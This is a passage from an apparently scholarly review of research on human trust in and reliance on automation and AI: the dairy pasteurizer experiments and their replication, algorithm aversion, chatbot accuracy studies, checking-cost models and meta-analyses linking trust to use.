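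*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* concludes that, as a result, under some conditions the supervisor hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. The supervisor may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is the better judge. Neither outcome requires prejudice against machines. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the authors' business school, ESMT Berlin, also contrasts these outcomes with "algorithm aversion", the usual explanation when professionals override software.

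Missing feedback distorts trust between people too. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. On the whole they badly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved, including those they had not trusted, became less cynical than participants who learned this only about the strangers they trusted. Only the feedback differed between the groups, so this is fairly direct evidence that not seeing how distrusted people would have behaved sustains the distrust.

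Lee and See's loop depends on users seeing how well a system works. Chatbot users often don't, because they can accept an answer and never learn whether it was true. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. Depending on the condition, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

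Reliance in these experiments began high and fell only when people saw evidence of error. If that holds more widely, chatbot users start out more like A than B, and misuse is the greater danger for them. But Jones and colleagues chose questions that are hard for people. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from. Someone asking about their own field might catch more of the mistakes.

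#### How much checking is worth it

A user who cannot count on feedback can check the work, at a price. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who receives an AI draft that contains an error with probability $q$. If there is an error, finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. An error that the worker finds costs $R$ minutes to repair, and one that slips through costs someone $c$ minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about $q/\kappa$ and saves $c - R$ minutes when it does, so checking pays only if $q$ is above

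$q^{\dagger} = \kappa/(c - R)$

With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is $\kappa \ln(q/q^{\dagger})$, or about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error and 4 minutes when 2% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain errors. A better AI saves this worker time, but it improves the finished work only once its error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

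Lijo also calculates the time lost to miscalibrated trust. When 10% of drafts contain an error, a worker who believes that only 1% do saves about 12 minutes on each draft but loses about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who is wrong by the same factor in the other direction loses about 7 minutes. Overtrust wastes more time and is harder to notice, because the worker who overtrusts looks faster.

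To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold, the worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Kalra and Paddock used the same arithmetic to estimate the number of miles without a death. An office could check 352 drafts, but it would have to check more if an error had worse consequences.

Lijo tested the prediction about overtrust on an AI reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When the reviewer was told that drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate.

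People may also rely on a system they know to be worse than themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In one example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand is worth 4.5 on average, minus the effort it takes, while handing over without checking is worth 3.1 and takes no effort. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes will therefore hand over everything if they value the effort saved at slightly more than 1.4, and nothing if they value it at slightly less.

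The worker hands over either every task or none because their payoff changes linearly with the share they hand over. The sharp jumps between manual and automatic control that Lee and See attribute to feedback can therefore also arise without it. In the example, the handover cuts the value of the work to the employer from about 7.1 to 4.9. The worker in this model knows the AI's limits, so a usage record would show heavy reliance despite very little confidence in the AI.

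#### Is trust the absence of checking?

Some recent models define trust by how rarely a person checks. That makes trust measurable, but it again treats an attitude as a behaviour. A user may leave an answer unchecked because it doesn't matter, and another may check an answer they fully expect to be right. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) finds no direct test of whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. It adds that how easy it is to check depends on the setting. Chatbot users can often look up a fact quickly, whereas in many professional settings nobody can check a recommendation independently at the moment of decision.

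Users' own accounts fit this doubt. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use chatbots, 38% said they always check the answers, 51% that they check some, and 11% that they never do. Their decisions depended on trust, but also on the risk, the stakes, their experience and their knowledge of the subject. People probably overstate how often they check, so 38% is probably an upper limit. Baltes and colleagues make the related point that many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway.

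With that reservation, the definition can be used in a model where the machine's capability isn't fixed. Lee and See's graph takes capability as given, but a company decides how much to spend on safety, and its decision may depend on how closely its customers are watching. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between users, who choose whether to adopt an AI system and whether to check it, and developers, who choose whether to make it safe.

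In their main numerical example, a developer earns 4 per round from a customer, pays 0.5 per round to make the system safe, and pays a penalty of 0.1 per round if it is unsafe. When customers never check, the unsafe developer makes 3.9 a round and the safe one 3.5. Customers who check leave after one bad round, so the unsafe developer averages only 0.39 over ten rounds, and safety is more profitable despite the small penalty. But once every developer is safe, customers gain nothing from the cost of checking and have a reason to stop. If they do, unsafe systems become more profitable again.

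The outcome depends on how easily users can check on developers. When checking is easy, developers in the simulation settle on building safe systems. When it is moderately hard, safety and checking rise and collapse in cycles. When it is very hard, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and users then abandon the technology. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used systems require penalties larger than the cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

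Their equations also contain a trap like B's, but for a whole market. If unsafe systems do users more harm than good, it is stable for all developers to be unsafe and nobody to adopt, however large the penalty. A developer with no customers pays no penalty, and making its system safe would cost money without attracting users who have already decided not to adopt.

Other users can also strengthen the loop. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it, and who learned the truth about the AI only by checking. Letting them learn from each other's experiences brought their opinions closer together but left overreliance at about 0.3, on a scale that weights unchecked answers by how wrong they were. Overreliance rose to about 0.5 when they could also see colleagues using the AI without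 checking, which made doing so more attractive. Making colleagues' checking visible reversed this increase. Biswas built the simulation to isolate mechanisms, not to forecast behaviour, so experiments are still needed to measure how strongly real colleagues influence each other in this way.

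## Laboratory experiments: trust when the experimenter sets the machine's performance

In a laboratory, a researcher can change how well a machine works and see what happens to people's trust. This shows whether performance affects trust, which surveys and field studies can rarely establish. Many of these experiments use what Lee and See call a "microworld", a simulation that keeps only the essentials of a real system. The best known simulates a dairy.

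### The milk pasteurizer

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray describe two experiments in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump and a heater to a valve. The valve sent milk between 70 and 85°C to the output vat, sent cooler milk through again, and discarded hotter milk, which had burned. Operators set the heater by hand, but could either set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

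According to Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the plant, the pump delivered exactly the flow requested, missed it by a constant proportion, or missed it by an amount that changed at random. Independently, the display could be accurate, constantly wrong or randomly wrong, which made nine versions of the pump. In the experiment Lee repeated, six male engineering students operated the plant and marked on a 100-millimetre line how much they trusted the pump and how competent, predictable and dependable they thought it was.

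The operators' trust rose with how competent the equipment seemed. They trusted the exact pump most and the randomly wrong one least, and the same was true of the display. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even when it had no effect on how well the plant ran.

The average size of a machine's errors is a poor guide to how much trust it will lose, because their predictability matters too. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. That is reasonable, because an operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10% too much can ask for 91 litres and get 100, but cannot correct for an error that is different every time. Knowing about a fault in advance also helps. Lee and See cite work by Victor Riley in which people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew what was wrong with it.

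People who came to distrust one function of a component also came to distrust its other functions, but not an independent component of the same plant. For example, a bad pump did not make them suspicious of the valve. This finding is hard to apply to a program that drafts letters, does sums and plans journeys through the same text box, because the user cannot see where one component ends and the next begins.

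Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Overall, by Jieun Lee's figures, they ran the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time.

Muir had expected trust to begin with predictability, but the experiments gave the reverse order. Muir and Moray checked which of the operators' ratings best predicted their overall trust at several points as they gained experience. The best predictor was faith early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. The result is a correlation between questionnaire answers, and with so few people, one or two unusual operators could have changed the order.

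### Rebuilding the dairy in Japan

Jieun Lee tested the order again at the University of Tsukuba. Twelve male students trained on the rebuilt plant and then ran all nine versions of the pump. Three crashed the plant by mismanaging the main vat, so Lee analysed the other nine. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points, from the first use of the automatic pump to the end of the experiment. Lee then tested twelve engineering students, half of them women, and analysed ten. Dependability was the best predictor at three points, and faith was the best at the other, after the last training session.

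*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication of *Trust in automation. Part II* and appeared in the same journal as the original. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as the only replication of that study and records the outcome as "failed".

| | Muir and Moray | Tsukuba, male students | Tsukuba, engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
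| Average performance score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Time on automatic | 11.7% | 63.9% | 26.9% |
| Errors that lowered overall trust | Pump and display | Random display errors | Random display errors |
| Best predictors of trust, early to late | Faith, dependability, predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, but faith after the last training session |
| Correlation of trust with use of the automatic pump | High | 0.31 | 0.09, not significant |

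Lee suggests that people now judge automation differently because it has become familiar since the 1980s. The results may also differ because the groups differed in nationality and training, Muir and Moray paid a bonus where Lee did not, and Lee had to guess some of the plant's settings. Lee's dependability item asked how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking how far they trusted it. A strong correlation between two such similar questions is weak evidence about how trust develops, and neither order is well established.

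The replications are more informative about how trust and performance can change separately. Among the nine male students, random errors in the display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100 but had no significant effect on the score. A pump that always delivered 10% too much lowered the average score to 90.8, compared with 95.1 for a pump with random errors, but had no significant effect on trust. Among the engineering students, random display errors likewise lowered trust, from about 84 to 75, and the constant pump fault lowered the score from 89.6 to 83.6 without a significant fall in trust.

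So the operators' trust responded more to what they saw on the screen than to what the plant produced. The engineering students did trust the constantly wrong pump about six points less than the exact one, and with groups this small, a real effect can easily miss statistical significance. But interviews suggest a reason for the loose link between trust and performance. Nine of the twelve male students knew something was wrong but could not tell whether the pump or its display was at fault.

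Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads within a component held up well among the engineering students. When the pump's display gave random errors, their trust in its control also fell, from 81 to 69, even though Lee had varied the control separately.

The link from trust to use was less well supported. The male students' correlation of 0.31 is less certain than 324 ratings would usually make it, because the ratings came from only nine people, who each gave 36. Those nine also differed widely in how they used the pump, with three running it only by hand and three only on automatic, however Lee changed its performance. The engineering students showed no reliable correlation between trust and use.

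Lee also recorded a gap between intention and use. After their first run with the automatic pump, 10 of 11 engineering students said they would like to use it, but 6 of the 11 ran the pump by hand in the experiment itself.

### Faults, recovery and self-confidence

Moray later used the dairy with John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See, in work published in 1992 and 1994. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments. In one, Lee introduced faults that either came and went or persisted, and had operators rate their trust as they worked. A fault lowered trust over several trials, with the largest drop coming first.

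Trust was also slow to recover. According to Lee and See, trust falls after a temporary fault and then climbs back, though in Lee and Moray's experiments it did not recover fully. When a fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

John Lee's next experiment added self-confidence. He asked operators to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand, and used both to predict how much they would use the automation. Leaving out some detail, a model of this kind looks like this:

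$U_t = a\,U_{t-1} + b\,(T_t - S_t) + B + e_t$

Here $U_t$ is the share of time on automatic in trial $t$, $T_t$ is trust, $S_t$ is self-confidence, $B$ is the person's standing bias for or against automation, and $e_t$ is the prediction error. The term $a\,U_{t-1}$ accounts for inertia, people's tendency to repeat what they did in the previous trial.

With invented values of $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.8$ and $B = 12$, an operator whose trust is 20 points above their self-confidence settles at 70% automatic control. A fault then lowers trust by 30 points, to 10 below self-confidence. Use of automatic control falls to 46% in the next trial, then 32%, then 23%, approaching 10%. Anyone who inferred trust from reliance just after the fault would overestimate it.

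The model John Lee fitted explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. It worked again in another experiment with different faults, where the individual biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. The fit is strong, but the model uses self-confidence, personal bias and past behaviour as well as trust, so the percentages don't measure the effect of trust alone.

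Another limitation of all the dairy experiments is that the researchers set the pump's performance but not the operators' trust. They know that faults caused trust to fall, but an operator who sees a fault may both distrust the pump and switch it off because of the fault. Distrust and switching off would then occur together even if distrust did not affect the decision. The experiments therefore give good causal evidence that performance affects trust, but weaker evidence that trust affects use.

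Self-confidence seems to matter outside the dairy too. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more in a city the drivers knew than in one they didn't. In another study, students were more confident in themselves than pilots were, and less willing to hand tasks to automation. The results from Jieun Lee's engineering students only mildly support a role for self-confidence. They ran the pump on automatic 31% of the time when they trusted the automatic control more than themselves, and 25% of the time when they trusted themselves more.

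#### Bad beginnings and rare failures

The timing of failures also affects trust. Lee and See cite work by Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis in which people trusted and relied on automation less if it began with low reliability, even after it had improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. If a developer releases an unreliable early version, people may therefore still trust and use the system less after its faults are fixed.

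Several researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust drops sharply. Lee and See list estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% from different systems, and conclude that no single threshold applies to every system, because trust also depends on when failures happen, how serious their consequences are and what people expected.

With very reliable automation, the problem is instead that people can miss its failures. People who had to watch a dependable automated system while doing other jobs missed many failures, although people whose only task was to watch caught nearly all of them. Researchers repeated the finding with experienced pilots and with rare faults. People detected later failures better after doing the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. John Lee's fourth experiment fits these findings, since operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it.

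#### When a car hands back control

Jieun Lee also tested recovery in a driving simulator, with 56 drivers aged 19 to 75. The simulated car steered, kept its distance and changed lanes on a motorway. Drivers rated their trust after reading about the car, after a practice run and after each of four drives. During the third drive, the car gave a short warning on a bend and handed back control. The cause was sudden fog, which the system could not handle, for half the drivers and a malfunction for the rest. Half the drivers had also read beforehand why the car might hand back control.

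Average trust dipped after the handover, though not significantly, and rose after an uneventful fourth drive, from 59 to 68 in the malfunction group and from 65 to 68 in the fog group. Reading the fuller explanation made no difference to the ratings. Individual drivers reacted in opposite ways. Trust fell after the handover in 36 drivers, 32 of whom had regained the lost trust by the end, and rose in the other 20. A driver may worry less about the car after coping with a failure than while still waiting for one.

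This recovery was more complete than the one in Lee and Moray's dairy, but the failure was milder. It happened once, came with a warning and ended when the driver took the wheel. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at most points. However, the thesis prints identical wording for this study's dependability and faith questions. Unless that is a mistake in the thesis, the study did not measure the two separately.

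### Expecting a machine to be perfect

Some people give up on a machine after one visible mistake, even though it still performs better than they do. In 2002 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published three experiments in which nearly 275 students in total searched images for a target and could use an aid. The students were biased towards relying on themselves. They said they preferred an automated aid to a human one, but they were more likely to reject good advice from the automated aid. Dzindolet's explanation is that people initially expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out.

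Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this more directly in 2015, in a paper that popularized the phrase "algorithm aversion". In five experiments they had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants first saw the results of a statistical model, a human forecaster, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's.

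People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human. When the model and the human made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the model faster. Better information about actual performance therefore made people less likely to use the better forecaster, the opposite of what a developer with a good product would expect.

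Some of this is rational. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an aid never errs and that it errs 20% of the time, so that on average they expect a 10% error rate. One mistake rules out perfection, so their estimate should double to 20% and their trust should fall. But if they would be wrong 30% of the time on their own, they should still take the aid's advice. It is irrational to conclude that the aid is worse than they are just because it is worse than they thought. This is harder to excuse in Dietvorst's participants, because some had seen both their own results and the algorithm's.

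It is less clear whether people react this way to any partner or only to machines. *The dynamics of trust* (2000), by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, reports that in a simulated pump plant, trust fell quickly when the partner's performance got worse, whether participants thought the partner was a machine or a person. The relation between trust and handing over the task had the same form in both cases but was weaker when participants thought the partner was a person. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel wholly responsible when their partner is a machine but share responsibility with a human one. If so, operators would feel partly to blame for a machine's mistakes and could avoid that blame by not using the machine.

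### People who prefer the algorithm

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the reverse in 2019. Across their experiments, people received the same advice on a numerical judgment, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. They moved about 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it and about 30% when they thought people had. Participants also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast song popularity and romantic attraction.

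Logg's and Dietvorst's results are compatible. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, so their answers reflect initial trust. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to choose the model if they had not seen it perform. People may begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see an error, as Dzindolet's account predicts.

The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living took less of the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. These limits matter for adoption because many AI products are meant for experts who compare the system with their own judgment.

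### Experiments with newer AI systems

Older experiments showed that people's beliefs about a system's reliability affect their trust separately from its actual reliability. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Kenya Oduor gave people a decision aid with either high or low reliability. How reliable they thought it was directly influenced how much they trusted it, and so did seeing the aid's algorithm, in words or as a diagram.

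Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, show that such beliefs can drift even when the system does not change. Participants worked with a simulated AI that drew boxes around objects in images. Some only said whether its answer was right, and others moved the boxes to correct it. Some participants believed the system was learning from their feedback, although it was not.

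All the groups came to think the system was getting less accurate, though its accuracy stayed constant. Participants who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate than those who only judged it did, and they trusted it less. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference.

Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two more experiments with a system that sorted passages of text by topic. Participants gave feedback by adjusting a list of the words that mattered most. Every group thought the system was improving, though it was not, and the kind of feedback made no difference. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier result to the task. A box round an object is right or wrong, so moving it means fixing a mistake. People choosing relevant words may feel they are teaching the system their own view, because the choice is partly a matter of taste.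 This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, such as using pictures instead of text, and the experiments cannot rule out those differences as the cause.

In practice, people whose job is to correct an AI's clear-cut errors may come to underrate it, because the work keeps drawing their attention to what it gets wrong. Other researchers have found a separate effect, that people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can correct it. A user might like having that control and still think worse of the system.

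The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues most closely resemble the dairy experiment, since the experimenters also set the machine's accuracy. Participants came to favour the accurate chatbot only when they found out the right answers afterwards. Dairy operators could see the milk going to waste, but when users have no comparable feedback, a change in the chatbot's accuracy may not affect their trust.

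### People who would not have taken part

Participants in these experiments already had access to the machine. Muir and Moray's operators practised for seven sessions before the main experiment and could switch the pump to automatic control whenever they liked. They did not have to buy the machine, ask a manager for it or trust it with anything valuable. Jieun Lee points out that students running a simulated plant know that nobody can get hurt, and that professional operators cannot dismiss small errors in the same way. Real risk could make people more reluctant to use a machine or more careful in learning how good it is, and experiments on a simulated dairy cannot show which.

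Some experiments let participants decide whether to use the system. Stephanie Drzakowski had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. Students who trusted and liked the screener used it more. This is closer to adoption than an experiment with a pump that is always running, but the screener was free, already installed and available with a single choice.

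In Jieun Lee's driving study, the 56 drivers rated their trust and also answered yes or no at each stage to whether they trusted the automated vehicle. After reading the description, 28 said yes. That rose to 34 after the practice run, 43 after the first drive, and 46 by the end. Most of the gain came from being in the car. But Lee had encouraged everyone to switch the automation on, and nobody tried to switch it off, so the 28 who had said no drove with it like the rest. On a real road they could have refused the first ride, and the study doesn't show how many of them would have.

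## Systematic reviews: Hoff and Bashir's three layers and the pooled effects

One experiment's result may depend on six unusual operators or an odd pump. A systematic review reduces that risk by gathering every study that meets stated criteria, and a meta-analysis also averages their results. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir published an influential systematic review, *Trust in Automation*, in 2015.

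Hoff and Bashir reviewed research from January 2002 to June 2013 and included 101 papers containing 127 eligible studies. To qualify, a paper had to report an experiment in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal. It also had to measure how trust, or a behaviour related to trust, varied with another factor.

Like the experiments it collects, the review leaves out people who would have refused to use the system. Its inclusion rule also accepts behaviour as a measure of trust. Its date range excludes the dairy experiments of the 1990s and all research on modern chatbots.

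### The three layers

Hoff and Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers. *Trust in automated vehicles* credits Marsh and Dibben with proposing the same layers earlier.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the setting and the person's state at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which rests on what someone knows before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which develops during use. The examples in the table come from Jieun Lee's summary of the model.

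| Layer | Factors | Present before first use? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional trust | Culture, age, gender, personality | Yes |
| Situational trust | Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence, mood | Yes, and may change during use |
| Initial learned trust | Reputation of the system or brand, experience of similar technology | Yes |
| Dynamic learned trust | Reliability, dependability, usefulness, transparency, appearance | No |

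The system's performance belongs to dynamic learned trust, which is half of one of the three layers. Ten of the fifteen factors in the table can affect someone who has never used the system. Performance can affect that person only indirectly, mainly through the system's reputation.

The number of factors doesn't show how strong each one is, and one crash may matter more than age and gender together. The layers also overlap. Lee points out that a person's disposition affects how dependable they judge a machine to be, so it still matters after the first use.

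### Two people and one safe taxi

In a hypothetical example, Ines and Paul are each deciding whether to take the same driverless taxi, which crashes less often than human drivers do. Neither has ridden in one. The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100. The example assumes that the influences add together, which Hoff and Bashir's model does not specify.

| Influence | Ines | Paul |
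|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 |
| Culture | +5: people around her readily hand tasks to machines | −5: people around him seldom do |
| Reputation | +12: a friend rides every week | −15: he read about a crash involving another company's car |
| Workload | +5: she has a report to finish on the way | 0: he has nothing to do but watch the road |
| Mood | +3: rested | −5: anxious after a bad morning |
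| Trust before the first ride | 75 | 25 |

Ines and Paul both rate their confidence in their own driving at 60, so Ines takes the taxi and Paul drives. Her trust can now grow with each uneventful ride, as in the loop that Lee and See describe, but his can't because he isn't riding. The taxi's safety did not cause the difference between them.

A calm day with work to do would raise Paul's trust only to 38. Learning that the crash involved a different company, and hearing a friend's good report, might raise it to 52. He would need both the calm day and the new information to reach 65 and take the ride. The company can do little about his morning or his upbringing, but it can publish its record and make clear which cars are its own.

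Researchers' knowledge of these influences is limited. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and Sycara compared students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. They warn that differences between the groups may reflect computer skills or experience with automation instead of national culture.

A lasting tendency to trust may also matter more for what people say than what they do. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this tendency did not predict whether people relied on an AI's help.

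The evidence on how workload affects trust is mixed. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) compared three studies that varied workload. Under the heavier load, trust was higher in one study, unchanged in another, and lower in the third. Other studies more often find that people rely on automation when a task gets harder, so Ines's report might lead her to take the taxi without raising her trust in it.

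### How strongly different factors affect trust

Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the size of such effects in *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*. They used 164 comparisons between conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

For the comparisons, they calculated $g$, the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the typical spread within a group. Across all factors, $g$ was +0.48. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the system more than about 68% of the other group do. The overall correlation, on a scale from −1 to +1, was +0.34. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, about 12%.

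| Factors | Comparisons ($g$) | Comparisons converted to a correlation | Correlations reported by studies ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.48 | +0.23 | +0.34 |
| To do with the automation | +0.53 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| To do with the person | +0.49 | +0.24 | +0.16 |

The middle column puts both kinds of result on one scale using $r = g/\sqrt{g^2 + 4}$, which assumes groups of equal size. The machine matters far more than the person in the correlations, but only slightly more in the comparisons. The two sets of studies probably examined different factors, so the safest conclusion is that both matter and that the machine's larger effect is uncertain. Schaefer and colleagues found too few studies of the environment to estimate its effect, so much of the situational layer remains untested.

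"To do with the automation" also covers more than performance, so +0.53 is not the effect of better performance alone. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), an earlier meta-analysis, used a similar division. Its robot-related factors had the strongest association with trust, and they included a robot's attributes as well as its performance, according to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*.

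Later reviews of AI separate some of these factors. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* pooled 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability predicted trust, and so did anthropomorphism, or how human a system seems. The paper acknowledges that some predictors have no bearing on performance, and suggests that designers could use the findings to "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". That could include giving a product a friendly voice instead of fixing its errors.

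Similar factors influence whether people accept AI. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance depended on an AI's capability, its role, the range of its expertise and how human it seemed. Acceptance is closer to the decision to use a system than trust is, but people can accept an AI in a study without using it in their daily work.

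Explainability is more weakly linked to trust than its popularity suggests. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of 0.194 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

### How strongly trust predicts reliance

The meta-analyses of trust cover the chain only as far as trust. Patton pooled studies of the next step, from trust to what people do. Each study had to measure trust with a questionnaire and separately record whether people used the automation or followed its advice. Patton calls this behaviour "dependence", which corresponds to reliance.

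The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from Muir and Moray's study of six dairy operators, but the same paper also has a correlation of −0.16. About half of the participants in the table come from one 2020 publication. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives an average of about 0.16, which falls to 0.10 without that publication.

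With a correlation this small, a trust survey forecasts use poorly. But Patton's correlations compare different people, so they don't rule out that raising a person's trust changes what that person does. Suppose one operator rates a controller at 80 and uses it 40% of the time, while another rates it at 50 and uses it 60% of the time. After a repair, each operator's rating rises by 10 points and their use by 10 percentage points. Trust and use rose together in each operator, yet the more trusting operator still uses the controller less.

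Experiments that vary a machine's reliability avoid this problem, and in Patton's review they consistently found that trust and reliance rose and fell together. Later, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A developer who sees a large gain in trust ratings after improving a system should therefore expect a smaller gain in use.

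Imperfect measures also weaken correlations. If $c_T$ and $c_R$ are the consistency of the trust and reliance measures, each between 0 and 1, then

$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{c_T\, c_R}$

If the two measures have plausible reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.22 would show up as 0.15. Measurement noise can explain part of the correlation's weakness but not most of it.

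The setting probably explains more. Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust has less influence on reliance when people cannot tell how much the automation is helping or have little freedom to decide. Like Lee and See, they also listed obstacles that change reliance without changing trust. A would-be passenger of a driverless taxi is free to refuse, which should strengthen trust's influence, but cannot see how much safer the ride is, which should weaken it.

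Most research on reliance also concerns automation that is always on, where people decide only whether to agree with it. Patton found few studies that let people choose whether to switch it on, even though that choice is closer to adoption. In Patton's own experiments with optional aids, people used the aid more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. John Lee's dairy experiments found the same pattern.

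Reliance may also lead to trust. Patton traces the habit of linking the two to a 1989 paper by Thomas Sheridan, who suggested that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to. A correlation between trust and reliance is consistent with either direction of cause.

### Does "trust" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that explanations such as "people ignore a good system because they do not trust it" are often empty. Their main example is complacency, the supposed state of mind of an operator who stops watching reliable automation. They called such ideas folk models and criticized them for replacing one label with another without breaking it into measurable parts, for being impossible to refute with evidence, and for being stretched to situations they were never meant to cover.

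The first criticism applies easily to trust. Zuboff's bank analysts never used their credit system. Saying that they distrusted it explains nothing if the only evidence of distrust is that they never used it. The explanation needs a measure of trust that is independent of use.

Many researchers do not measure trust separately from reliance. Patton lists several published studies that use reliance as a measure of trust. Some articles on programming assistants treat the share of suggestions that programmers accept as their trust in the tool. Baltes and colleagues note that some of this work was co-written by employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, who have an interest in more people adopting such tools. Even using Hoff and Bashir's layers does not prevent the confusion, since *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* defines situational trust as "trusting behavior".

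Questionnaires can blur the difference too. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that researchers can measure trust as a user's view of a system's performance together with their inclination to rely on it. Such a score combines a belief, an attitude and an intention, which are separate links in the chain from performance to use. According to Patton, a 2021 review found over 30 ways of measuring trust, including questionnaires, heart rate and eye movements.

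Defenders of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them) replied to Dekker and Hollnagel that many experiments support these ideas, and that researchers can define each by how they measure it. In a separate dispute over situation awareness, *Broken components versus broken systems* argues that Dekker had adopted one approach to the idea without saying so, which was bound to lead him to question the whole idea. By analogy, a critic who takes trust to be a hidden state that no one can observe will reject it, even though researchers can test it if they treat it as an attitude that people can report.

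Patton's results answer part of the criticism. If trust questionnaires only measured reliance under another name, the two would correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation is about 0.15. A correlation that low also makes it harder to claim that low trust explains why a particular person does not use a system. The experiments on reliability support that claim better, and three studies in Patton's review found that trust accounted for part of the link between a machine's reliability and people's use of it.

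Theories of trust have also made predictions that failed, such as Muir's about the order in which trust develops. These failures show that evidence can refute the theories.

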